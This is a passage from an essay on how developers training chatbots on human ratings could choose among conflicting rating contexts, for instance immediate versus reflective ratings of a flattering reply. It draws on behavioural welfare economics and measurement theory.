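Suppose researchers could predict how the woman would rate her three replies after many kinds of reflection, in which she learned the facts in different orders and talked to different people. If she preferred the correction to the flattery every time, a developer could rank those two replies without deciding which kind of reflection was best. The result would also show that her preference didn't depend on one book or one persuasive friend.

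The amount of agreement would depend on which reflection procedures the researchers included. A person's conclusions after two weekends with the same briefing material would probably agree more than her conclusions after a weekend with friends and a weekend with opponents. If the researchers included brainwashing, they could prevent agreement on almost anything, and if they left it out, they would need a reason. They couldn't say that brainwashing would give her the wrong values if the purpose of the exercise is to find out what her values are.

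Agreement can also have a cause that gives it no authority. In another of Carlsmith's examples, people enter a machine that produces intense bliss and regularly come out believing that time in the machine is the highest good. Their agreement may show that they have discovered something, or only that the machine affects everyone's brain in the same way. If there were an independent truth about what is good, agreement between people who had reflected separately could be evidence for it, just as agreement between independent witnesses is evidence about a crime. On Brandt's and Railton's theories, there is no such independent truth, because a person's informed reaction is what makes something good for them.

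Different ways of reflecting could all lead one person to the same answer, while different people still reached different answers. Norlin notes that one can require full information without holding that all informed people would want the same things. If a developer found that reflection led one user to prefer blunt criticism and another to prefer gentle encouragement, the developer would still have to decide how to treat a user whose preference was unknown.

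Even if every form of reflection led the woman to the same answer, she would still have to decide whether to follow it. Carlsmith describes a friend who worried that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain, and replies that the friend would not have to obey that self. If the woman learned that every form of reflection would eventually make her love flattery, she could take this as advice from someone who knew more than she did, or she could take it as a warning and ask the chatbot to keep correcting her mistakes.

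## Can averaging, agreement across contexts or the rater's own choice settle the standard?

Every real rating condition and every form of ideal reflection is disputed as the standard, so developers might prefer a rule that doesn't name one context. They could rank one reply above another only when a person prefers it in every context, average her ratings across contexts, or let her say how she wants to be consulted.

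Economists began to need such a rule when experiments showed that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant to their welfare. Economists traditionally infer welfare from choice, so if Norman would pick a salad over a sandwich, they conclude that he is better off with the salad. But the economist Douglas Bernheim points out that when Norman orders next week's lunch today, he may choose one meal if he has just eaten and the other if he is hungry. His choices then conflict, so someone ordering for him couldn't tell from them alone which meal to pick.

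### Ranking replies only when every context agrees

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed to rely on the choices that don't conflict and leave the rest undecided.

Bernheim and Rangel's method requires a line between the item and the context. If the item included every detail of the situation, "reply X read in a hurry" and "reply X read at leisure" would be different items, and no two ratings could conflict. They suggest drawing the line by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A green car is still green if a friend picks it for you, so its colour is part of the item. How tired the chooser is and which option they read first could change, so those are part of the context.

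Let S be a set of replies on offer, and let C(S, c) contain the replies that a person is willing to choose from S in context c. Let D be the set of situations (S, c) that we admit as evidence. The rule is then

x ranks above y if and only if, for every (S, c) in D where S contains both x and y, y is not in C(S, c)

x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. We can apply this to the woman who shows a chatbot her work if we assume that she always chooses the reply she would rate highest at the time.

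| Replies on offer | Her choice at once | Her choice after half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| X (flatters), Y (corrects), Z (evades) | X | Y |
| X, Y | X | Y |
| X, Z | X | X |
| Y, Z | Y | Y |

She never chooses Z when X or Y is available, so both rank above Z. She sometimes chooses X over Y and sometimes Y over X, so neither ranks above the other.

The rule can't produce a circular ranking if we know what a person would choose from every set of options. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. When all three are on offer, she has to pick one, say a. Since she chose a while c was available, c no longer ranks above a, which breaks the circle. A developer who collected only pairwise choices would miss the choice from all three.

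Bernheim also proves that no other rule meets three modest requirements. The ranking must not be circular. It must place one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. And if she chooses an option in a situation that counts as evidence, the ranking must not place any other available option above it. Anyone who wants to rank X against Y therefore has to give up one of these requirements or change which situations count as evidence.

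If the developer drops the immediate choices from D, Y ranks above X, and dropping the later choices instead reverses the order. The rule gives no reason to prefer either change, so the developer decides the question of flattery by choosing which contexts to admit.

Admitting more contexts can't help, because it can only remove rankings. When the same replies are on offer in every context and choices follow ratings, a ranking can be blocked by any one context in which the rater disagrees with it. Suppose that late at night the woman can't face any more work and rates the evasive reply (Z) above the correction (Y). If the developer admits that context, Y no longer ranks above Z. If the rule used individual ratings, a single stray one could also block a ranking, so a developer would have to apply the rule to average ratings in each context.

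### Which contexts may a developer exclude?

Bernheim's main reason for excluding a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers, and takes the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again. If she prefers pears to apples, she chose correctly, though her reason was wrong.

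Regret alone doesn't identify a mistake in this sense. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may just see things differently afterwards. If she says she thought the box contained bananas, we know she had the facts wrong.

Whether the woman's immediate ratings pass this test depends on what she believed. If she believed the flattering reply's praise, the developer has a good reason to exclude the 8 she gave it. If she knew about the mistake and enjoyed the praise anyway, both of her ratings count and the order of X and Y remains unsettled. The developer could find out by asking her, right after she rates the reply, whether she thinks her work contains any mistakes.

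Choices alone can't show whether people judge better in advance or in the moment, so immediacy by itself doesn't justify excluding a rating. When people's advance and in-the-moment choices conflict, economists often treat the advance choice as the one that reveals what people want. Bernheim wonders whether economists who favour the long view are successful people who work very hard and think everyone else should be more like them. He and Rangel reply that someone could equally argue that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance.

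Even excluding judgments that rest on a misunderstanding is open to dispute. Bernheim describes an experiment on compound interest that offered people two kinds of investment. One might put $10 in an account that earns 6% a day for 15 days, while the other pays $24 after 15 days. The two are worth the same, apart from rounding, but some people value them differently. If someone fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim excludes her valuation of the first investment and keeps her valuation of the second.

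The economist Robert Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that a growth rate and a final sum describe the same payment in two ways, like two languages, and that neither is more correct. He also points out that the test measures whether people know some mathematics, not how they reached their valuations. The second objection seems stronger than the first, because someone who can't convert 6% a day into dollars doesn't know how much she will have to spend, and most people would want to know that. But a low test score is only indirect evidence that she got a particular choice wrong. Similarly, a developer who excluded ratings from everyone who failed a statistics quiz would probably lose many sound judgements about whether an explanation was clear.

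Bernheim's test also relies on distinguishing what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. He defers to people about the first, and about the second when they have the facts right. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that this distinction is clear enough to be useful. Norma wants apples because she thinks they are tasty or healthy, and she could be wrong about either. One could also say that she wants them only as a means to a good snack, a good day or a good life. The woman's wish for praise is just as hard to classify. If she wants to feel good tonight, she is the best judge of whether the reply achieved that. If she wants praise because she thinks it will help her improve, she may be mistaken, and the test could exclude her rating.

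Sunstein would defer to people's choices about their own lives only if they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. Even then, he would let strong evidence of harm override their choices. His approach would make it easier to exclude the woman's immediate ratings, but someone would have to decide that her pleasure in the praise is a bias. He accepts that it involves contested views about welfare, and argues that any policy of deferring to informed choices does too.

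### Is an incomplete ranking any use?

If a developer excludes only clear misunderstandings, conflicting ratings will often remain, and the agreement rule will leave many pairs of replies unranked. Sugden made this complaint in a 2018 book, calling the rule "rather unhelpful", but conceded in his later response that the remark was unfair. Thoma (2020) defends the rule's incompleteness in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. If a person's choices conflict and none of them is a mistake, she thinks we should accept that there is no definite answer about which option serves the person's interests better.

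Bernheim answers that conflicting choices can still set limits on what something is worth to a person. Suppose Norman has two football tickets, and the lowest price he would accept for them varies with the context but is always between $50 and $60. We can then say that using the tickets is worth $50 to $60 to him. If going to the match costs him $20 in petrol and parking, he should go, and if it costs $80, he should stay at home. His choices fail to settle whether he should go only when the cost is between $50 and $60.

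The range of answers across contexts can be surprisingly narrow. Bernheim describes a study of American workplace pensions in which employees contributed at a default rate unless they opted out. Judging by their behaviour, opting out was extremely costly for the average worker, but most explanations of that behaviour imply that the cost would be very small in other contexts. Even so, the best default didn't depend heavily on which context counted, because only people who opt out bear the cost, and for them it was much lower than average.

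A developer could look for limits on the value of chatbot replies in a similar way. Suppose someone would wait at least two extra minutes for a correction instead of an evasive reply, however the developer asked her. If the correction takes one extra minute to write, it is worth the wait in every context. The developer can conclude this without comparing ratings across contexts, because each answer is a choice made within one context.

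But limits don't help when raters favour X in one context and Y in another. An economist can report that the answer is uncertain, but a chatbot has to give the woman some reply. The agreement rule gives the developer a reason to avoid Z, but the developer needs another reason to choose between X and Y.

### Choosing the weights for an average

Averaging ratings across contexts ranks every pair of replies. Training already does this by default, with weights set by the mix of contexts in the data, but a developer could choose the weights deliberately. Any positive weights put X and Y above Z, as the agreement rule does, but the order of X and Y depends on whether the woman's immediate ratings get more than 60% of the weight.

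Weighting contexts equally doesn't avoid the choice, because a developer still has to decide what counts as one context. With two contexts, Y averages 6.5 and X averages 6. But suppose the developer splits the immediate context into morning and evening, and the woman's immediate ratings are the same at both times. X then has the higher average, about 6.7 to Y's 6.3, although her opinions haven't changed.

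Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, offer a principled way to interpret the weights. They call a context that affects a person's choices but not her welfare a "frame". They assume that people choose as they should in one frame, the "normative frame", and that a policymaker doesn't know which frame it is. The weight on a frame can then be the probability that it is the normative one. A developer who was 70% confident in the woman's considered ratings would give them a weight of 0.7, which puts Y first by 6.7 to 5.2.

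This gives the weights a clear meaning, but nothing in her ratings would justify 70% rather than 30%. Naik and Reck also allow the weights to be read as philosophical judgements about how much each view of her welfare should count. The developer would then have to defend them as value judgements.

Naik and Reck compare the problem to weighing the interests of different people. A tax reform may benefit one person and harm another, and economists often judge it by a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, which is the same formula with people in place of contexts. There is a familiar moral argument for counting people equally, but it is much less clear that a person's hurried and unhurried reactions deserve equal weight. Giving the woman's hurried opinion less weight doesn't wrong her, as long as she doesn't mind.

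Averaging has a second difficulty. To add up two people's welfare, we have to know whether a gain to one is as large as a gain to the other. Similarly, to average the woman's ratings, we have to know whether a point she gives immediately represents as much approval as one she gives half an hour later. Suppose she uses the scale more cautiously at first, so that one immediate point represents as much approval as two later points. X's immediate lead of two points then equals four later points, which is more than Y's later lead of three, so X now wins with equal weights.

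More ratings on the same scale wouldn't show whether this is so. Bernheim argues that when people rate their happiness on a scale without units, we can't separate a change in how they feel from a change in how they use the scale. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to have it reversed. Bernheim thinks they have probably adjusted the scale to a new idea of what is normal.

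Naik and Reck argue that for money to serve as a common unit, there would have to be some starting situation in which the person is equally well off in every frame and any given sum is worth the same to her in every frame. This may be plausible for some financial decisions, but it is less plausible for someone whose wish for reassurance is much stronger the night before a deadline. Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved the problem, which they argue is essentially the same as comparing the welfare of different people.

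They also consider policymakers who can't settle on one set of weights. These policymakers could list all the weights that seem plausible and judge each option by its lowest score under any of them. If every possible weighting is plausible, that score is the reply's worst rating. X's worst rating is 4 and Y's is 6, so Y, the correction, wins. This cautious rule has some appeal for a chatbot because it favours replies that the user won't come to dislike.

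But the cautious rule also requires judgement. If the developer thinks the weight on immediate ratings should be between 0.7 and 0.9, X's lowest score is 6.8 and Y's is 6.1, so X, the flattering reply, wins. The result can also change if all the immediate ratings shift by the same amount. Suppose the woman's immediate ratings were three points lower, so that she gave X and Y 5 and 3 instead of 8 and 6. X's worst rating would still be 4, but Y's would be 3, and X would win although neither gap between the two replies had changed. This shift wouldn't change the ranking under an ordinary average, because both replies' averages would fall by the same amount.

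### Letting the rater choose how to be consulted

Instead of choosing the weights, a developer could ask the woman which of her ratings should count. She might say, "Ask me after I've had half an hour to think." This is attractive because the developer wants to predict her approval, and she knows better than anyone how she reacts to criticism. It also allows for differences between people. A confident writer might ask the developer to use her first reactions, while someone who knows she falls for flattery might not.

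A similar idea is behind the best-known defence of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case:

- People already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them to act on it, as a signpost does.
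- People have a self-control problem, and the nudge helps them to overcome it.
- People would be content with the result of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards.

Sunstein accepts that in the third kind of case the criterion doesn't pick out one answer on its own. His example is Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's reply that any nudge which changes Thomas's decision would then make him better off as judged by himself. The woman could be in the same position if she would be equally content with a flattering chatbot or a critical one once she had got used to it.

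Sugden (2016) argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their criterion. The broader reading covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism. The narrower one covers far fewer, because it requires that people want to make the choices the nudge encourages. Sugden (2017) defended this argument in a reply to Sunstein. Asking people how they want to be consulted fits the narrower reading, because the developer would be acting on a wish they had expressed.

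Which standard a rater chooses can also depend on the context. On a quiet Sunday she may ask for half an hour to think, but on the night before a deadline she may want the developer to go by her first reaction. The developer could ask her which request to follow, but her answer could also depend on her mood and when she was asked.

Bernheim and Rangel explain why this regress has no natural end. A choice between two ways of choosing is one more choice situation. Adding it to the evidence can't make the agreement rule more decisive unless we also discard the choices made in the way the person rejected. Discarding them assumes that her choice about how to choose has more authority than her other choices. We could ask her to confirm this at a higher level, but the same question would arise there, and her choices at successive levels might keep contradicting one another.

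They add that the person often has to make the higher choice from one side of the dispute. If she decides in advance whether her advance choices or her in-the-moment choices should count, she decides at a distance from the reward. When the woman says on Sunday that her calm judgement should count, she is relying on that same calm judgement. Someone who thinks that people overthink things at a distance will object to this decision for the same reason.

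The regress does no harm if she always gives the same answer. If she asked for half an hour whether the day was quiet, a deadline was near or she had just been praised, the developer would have no conflict to resolve. This applies the agreement rule to her wishes about how to be consulted, and it is useful for the same reason and has the same limits.

### When choosing changes the outcome

Even a consistent choice about how to choose may not show what someone prefers. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) consider a person who has to divide some money with a friend. She wants all of it but would feel guilty about taking it, so she splits it equally. She secretly wishes someone else would decide to give her everything. If we offer to hand the decision to someone who is sure to do so, she refuses, because accepting would also make her feel guilty. Her choices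 all suggest that she prefers the equal split, although she would be happier if she received all the money without having any say.

Her choices can't reveal this. Suppose the full sum is worth 10 to her and an equal split is worth 6, but guilt would subtract 7 if she chose the full sum. That leaves 3, so she chooses the equal split. Another person might feel no guilt but value the full sum at 3 and the equal split at 6 because she cares about her friend, and she would make the same choice. Offering to let someone else decide doesn't distinguish the two if the first person would feel just as guilty about accepting that offer.

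Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which people can have feelings about every stage of a decision, such as choosing a restaurant and then a dish. Whatever value we assume a person places on the outcomes themselves, we can find a set of feelings that fits every choice we observe at every stage. So her choices don't show how much she values the outcomes unless we assume that some stage arouses no feelings.

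They also ran an online experiment in which people divided small sums with a partner. In one task, participants chose between keeping $2 while the partner got $0.50 and keeping $4 while the partner got nothing. In other tasks, a computer chose, or participants could take a payment and quietly avoid the decision. Participants rated their guilt, pride and five other reactions to each option, and the researchers used their choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered to them.

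By this measure, people were better off with a given division when the computer picked it without showing the alternatives than when they picked it themselves. The difference was larger for unequal divisions, as one would expect if guilt was part of the cause. Letting people avoid the decision didn't provide a neutral measure either, because having the option to share made avoiding the decision less attractive, and having the option to avoid it made taking part less attractive. These results depend on how well people can report and predict their feelings on five-point scales, but they give some reason to doubt that stepping back from a choice removes the feelings that come with choosing.

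The woman could have similar feelings about asking for criticism. She may take pride in wanting the truth, which could make the request appealing even if she dislikes the criticism. If a developer made the chatbot more critical by default, she would get the criticism without the pride. Her request is therefore weaker evidence about which replies she would prefer than it first appears.

A developer could still have a good reason to follow the woman's request. Thoma notes that we can defer to people out of respect for their autonomy, or out of humility about what is good for others, while accepting that they may be wrong. On this view, her request matters because the decision is hers to make, even if it doesn't reveal the correct context. The developer would be relying on a principle about who should decide, which many people accept, and could offer a setting she can change.

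The developer would still have to choose when to offer the setting and what to do for people who never touch it. In American workplace pensions, raising the default contribution from 0% to 3% of pay strongly affects how much employees contribute, although they are free to choose another rate. Many chatbot users would probably also keep the default setting. If the chatbot learned from their immediate ratings by default, the developer would in practice have chosen that context for them.

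## Could more measurement show which context is right?

A developer who would rather not choose a context for millions of users might hope that a large enough study would show which conditions reveal what people really approve of. Researchers who study exams have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, because pupils get different marks from different examiners on different days. Their theories of measurement help to show what a bigger study could settle.

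### What counts as error

Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Nobody can observe T or E, so the theory defines T as the average score someone would get over many repetitions of the measurement. But someone still has to decide what counts as a repetition. It could be a second exam on the same day with the same examiner, or a new exam a month later with a different one. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, notes that a test has as many reliabilities as there are definitions of a repetition.

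A true score in this sense can be wrong about the person. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, so does the average of many weighings. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick therefore distinguished the average over repetitions from a "platonic" true score, a property the person really has. Brennan complains that people often discuss the average as if it were the truth.

The approval A(x, c) is the average of repeated ratings in context c, so it is a true score of the averaged kind. The woman who shows a chatbot her work therefore has two true scores for the flattering reply, 8 when she rates it immediately and 4 when she rates it after half an hour.

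In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach obtained funding for a handbook of measurement. He suggested starting with a few weeks on reliability, which he thought researchers already understood, but his team never got past that topic. Their 1972 book on it set out generalizability theory, in which the investigator must specify the conditions she wants to generalise over, such as examiners, exam questions or occasions. She would accept any observation under those conditions equally, and a person's "universe score" is the average over all such observations. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that the theory avoids the term "true score" because different decision-makers may want to generalise to different sets of conditions.

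To see what difference this makes, suppose that a developer wants to rank replies. She has measured how much their ratings vary, and has divided the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into three parts:

- 4 comes from differences between the replies' average ratings across all contexts.
- 3 comes from replies doing better in some contexts and worse in others.
- 2 comes from chance variation.

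Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects what the developer wants to know. If she wants to know how people rate the replies across contexts in general, the reliability of a single rating is 4/9, or 44%. If she only wants to know how they rate the replies in the context she used, it is (4 + 3)/9 = 7/9, or 78%. The ratings are the same in both calculations, but the 3 counts as error in the first and as part of the true score in the second because she is asking a different question.

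More ratings would help, but how much depends on that question. If she averages n ratings of each reply from one context, the chance variation shrinks to 2/n. As n grows, reliability approaches 100% for that context, but it cannot exceed 4/7, or 57%, for contexts in general. Ten ratings, one from each of ten randomly chosen contexts, would raise the general figure to 4/(4 + 5/10) = 89%. She can therefore use the theory to plan her data collection once she has decided what the ratings should represent.

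In real data, reliability can depend just as much on the question being asked. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters judged the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84. The variance from the two interviewers obtaining different pictures of the same survivors was almost as large, at 1.82. The reliability of one rating from one interview was 0.33. If the researchers had wanted to know only what that interviewer would find, the same figures would have given a reliability of 0.66.

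A developer can't tell which context is right by comparing reliabilities, because fixing the conditions of measurement can raise reliability while narrowing what the results cover. Brennan (1992) gives an example in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*. One investigator wants to know how well people write on essay topics in general, and gets a reliability of 0.74. Another always uses the same three topics and gets 0.88 from the same data, but he can't say how well people would write about anything else. An investigator who fixed every condition would have no error, by definition, but would learn nothing about other conditions.

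### What complete data would leave open

Imagine that researchers had finished the job and knew exactly how every person would rate every reply in every context. The argument that a developer would still have to make a decision about values has four steps:

1. Ratings can reveal A(x, c) for every reply x and every context c.
2. A developer who trains a system on approval needs one ranking of the replies. When the ranking differs between contexts, she has to choose a context or decide how much weight each one gets.
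3. Two developers can agree on every value of A(x, c) and still disagree about the weights.
4. More ratings can't settle their disagreement, because both developers would predict the same ratings. To justify her weights, each needs a further premise about what approval is for.

Two developers who both know all six of the woman's ratings could still disagree about which to use. One might think that a chatbot should mainly give people the confidence to carry on, and so use her immediate ratings. The other might think that it should mainly help people produce good work, and so use her later ones.

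The argument applies only where contexts disagree, since Bernheim and Rangel's rule can rank the other replies without any weights. It also doesn't imply that all weights are equally good. The further premise doesn't have to be controversial, and may be so obvious that nobody notices it.

The third step is the easiest to challenge. Perhaps one of the developers must be missing a fact, even if she knows all the ratings. For example, she might not know that a context is defective or that its ratings predict something important. There might also be a fact about what the woman truly prefers, or about which reply is morally better.

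### Ratings that nobody would defend

We can rule out some rating conditions as the standard without taking a view about values, because they don't measure A(x, c) for the reply the developer cares about. If the rating page cuts off the second half of every reply, raters judge a different text from the one the developer asked about. If a software fault swaps the two buttons, the computer records the opposite of the raters' judgement.

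Some errors by the person choosing are nearly as clear. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often don't choose the cheapest. It seems fair to call this a mistake, because people want to pay less for the same thing, and anyone can work out which tariff is cheapest without asking what the customer thinks.

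But in many conflicts between contexts, there is no such independent way to rank them. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug, then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Everyone would go home with either a mug or some money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for such a large gap, but the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

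Hunger raises the same difficulty. In another study, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. One could say that hunger distorted the afternoon choices, or that people who have just eaten forget how much they enjoy a chocolate bar when they are hungry. The second interpretation is especially plausible if the snack will arrive in the late afternoon.

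Identifying defective conditions therefore shortens the list of possible standards, sometimes by a lot, but it can easily leave more than one.

### Ratings that predict what happens later

A developer could also choose the context whose ratings best predict something that matters later. Suppose she followed up with a group of job applicants who had shown a chatbot their work, and found the correlations below. The numbers are invented.

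| Later outcome | Correlation with immediate ratings | Correlation with ratings after half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The user still subscribes a year later | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| An employer invites the user to an interview | 0.1 | 0.4 |

She should use the immediate ratings if their purpose is to keep subscribers, and the later ones if it is to get people interviews. Once she has stated her purpose, the choice is an empirical question, and she could get it wrong.

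Many disagreements about rating conditions are probably disagreements about predictions, which measurement could help settle. For example, people often favour time to think because they expect it to lead to fewer regrets. If a study found that it didn't, many of them would change their minds without changing their values.

The more precise a stated purpose is, the more it settles. If the purpose is to predict which of two replies users will click on, little is left to decide, because the clicks show which predictor is better. If the purpose is to help users do well, someone has to decide whether that means getting an interview, feeling confident or learning to spot mistakes. If several of these matter, someone also has to decide how much of one to give up for another, which is again the problem of choosing weights. A developer might try to avoid these decisions by asking users a year later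 whether the chatbot had helped them, but she would still face the original question of when and how to ask.

Judging ratings by how well they predict later outcomes also means treating approval only as evidence of those outcomes. If interviews were all that mattered, a developer with enough data could train the chatbot on interviews and stop asking for ratings. But many people think users should have a say in how a chatbot treats them, even if they are bad at predicting what will help. On that view, a user's rating should carry some weight in itself, and no correlation with later outcomes can measure how much.

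### Is there a true preference underneath?

Perhaps the woman has a real preference, and one set of her ratings expresses it better than the other. Choosing a context would then be like choosing the more accurate of two thermometers. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, similarly defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

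Her ratings alone can't show which context is the better thermometer. Let T(x) be her true preference for reply x, and let b(x, c) be the distortion that context c adds:

A(x, c) = T(x) + b(x, c)

If her immediate ratings are the true ones, T is 8, 6 and 3, and half an hour's thought distorts her ratings by −4, +1 and −1. If her later ratings are true, T is 4, 7 and 2, and rating at once distorts them by +4, −1 and +1. Both accounts reproduce all six ratings. More generally, adding any amount to T(x) and subtracting it from b(x, c) in every context leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

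To separate the two, researchers need a theory of which influences are distortions. Infante and colleagues give the example of a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments conflict, so the physician fits a model in which people give extra weight to losses and misjudge probabilities, removes both effects, and acts on what remains. This works if the extra weight on losses is a bias. But if the patient cares more about losses than gains and would defend that attitude, the correction removes part of what the patient cares about.

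Many behavioural economists use some version of this approach, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante and colleagues think it rests on a false picture of the mind, in which an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists try to explain errors, but these economists offer no psychological account of how the inner agent would reach its consistent preferences.

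They illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But that knowledge may not settle whether the health benefit outweighs the pleasure. If it doesn't, he makes no mistake in reasoning when he follows his inclination and takes the more prominent one. So even without any errors, Joe's choices might still depend on the context.

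Even if a fully rational person would make his choices consistent, consistency alone doesn't determine which choice he should give up. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination but allows either preference without the other. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, initially had both preferences. He wrote that people must resolve such cases by reflection, and that "deduction will typically be of little relevance". SuperReasoner could likewise become consistent by always taking the fruit, but if he settled on fruit arbitrarily, we would learn little about Joe from his decision.

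Hausman defends purification by arguing that a preference is a judgement about which option is better, all things considered, so the position of a cake should not affect it. But he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in a later note, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, which relies on what it calls structural rationality instead of an inner agent. If that means judging people by how well their attitudes fit together, it avoids the doubtful psychology but still wouldn't show whether a student with two prices for a mug should raise one or lower the other.

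Thoma agrees that purification faces a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are actual mental states, every inconsistent choice goes against what the person really thinks best at the time, which is implausible. If they are only what the person would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't mean a curious person with a lot to learn should stop.

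Her solution is to look for desires about features of the options rather than a ready-made preference between them. Joe wants to enjoy his lunch and to stay healthy, and he combines the two desires only when he has to choose. If he takes the cake because he thinks it is sugar-free, he has made a mistake by the standard of his own desires. If he takes it because it is at the front, he may have made no mistake, because his desires aren't precise enough to rank the two options. In that case, the inconsistency is evidence that neither option is definitely better for him.

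This seems the most convincing account of the woman's ratings too. She wants reassurance, and she wants her work to be good. When a rating rests on a false belief about the reply, further questions can reveal the error, just as the customer's need for 8K resolution showed what was wrong with her first rating. But if the woman has never settled how much reassurance she would give up for better work, researchers can't find out by asking her more often.

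Even correcting clear errors assumes a principle about when respect for someone's judgement allows others to correct it. Thoma asks why someone who defers to other people about their aims, even though they may be wrong about what is good for them, should not also defer to their mistaken views about how to achieve those aims. Most people would probably answer that the woman would want to know about a factual error. That is a good answer, but it relies on that principle.

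### If there are moral facts

Some philosophers believe in moral facts that are true regardless of what anyone approves of. If they are right, one of the replies may really be better than the others, and people may recognise this more often in one context than in another. A developer who chose the less reliable context would be making a mistake, even if the choice matched her own values.

This possibility shows that a normative decision need not be arbitrary or a matter of taste. But the developer still could not find the right context from ratings alone. An engineer can test two thermometers in melting ice because she knows its temperature from other evidence. To test two rating contexts this way, the developer would need replies whose moral quality she already knew.

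She could start with easy cases. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help someone poison a neighbour, so she could find the context in which raters most reliably reject such help, and then trust that context on harder questions. This method is reasonable, but it begins with moral judgements about the easy cases. It may also reveal little, because wording and format tend to have little effect when the answer is obvious. Even if raters in one context are slightly better at rejecting help with poisoning, they might be no better at judging flattery.

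If there are moral facts, the choice of context has a right answer. Agreement between forms of reflection may be a clue to that answer, but a developer needs moral argument as well as data to find it.

### Putting a price on an oil spill

Economists had to set standard conditions for a survey in 1993, when the US government was writing rules on how much polluters should pay after an oil spill. Some damage is easy to price, such as a fishing boat's lost catch. It is harder to price the loss to people who never visit the coast but are glad it is unspoiled. The usual way to estimate this loss was to ask people what they would pay to prevent a similar spill.

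The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), the panel reviewed awkward results. In one study, people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. In another, more people offered to support a river conservation fund when the donation was hypothetical than when they had to pay at once. The panel also accepted that nobody could check the survey values against an independent measure of the loss.

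It nevertheless concluded that the surveys could be useful under the right conditions, which included the following:

- Interviewers should ask the question as a vote on a tax, because people are used to voting and have no strategic reason to answer dishonestly.
- They should usually conduct the interviews face to face.
- They should wait until long enough after the spill for people to believe that the coast will recover.
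- Just before the main question, they should remind people of similar places that the oil didn't reach.
- They should also remind people what else they could buy with the money. This reminder should be "more than perfunctory, but less than overwhelming".

Many of these recommendations rest on evidence or predictions about how people answer surveys, and better studies could overturn them. Others do not, such as the recommendation on how much the people surveyed should know. The panel wrote that it "must decide on the standard of knowledgeability." It thought respondents should know at least as much as an average voter in a real referendum, and recommended telling them more. Studies can show how the average answer changes as people learn more, but not how much they should know before their answers count.

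For damage that has already happened, Arrow and colleagues accepted that the correct measure in principle is the smallest compensation people would accept. They instead recommended asking what people would pay, because they expected that to give a lower figure. They also advised survey designers to choose the option that tends to give the lower value whenever the right design was unclear.

The panel's main reason for preferring low estimates was empirical, since people tend to overstate what they would pay. But correcting that bias alone would mean aiming for estimates as likely to be too low as too high, and the panel accepted that its advice might over-correct. An estimate that is too low saves the polluter money at the public's expense, and one that is too high does the opposite, so preferring low estimates includes a judgement about which error is worse.

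Arrow and colleagues did not expect their guidelines to end the argument. They suggested that both sides in a lawsuit approve a survey's most important features in advance if possible, and that judges and juries treat its result as a starting point.

### Standard daylight and standard eyes

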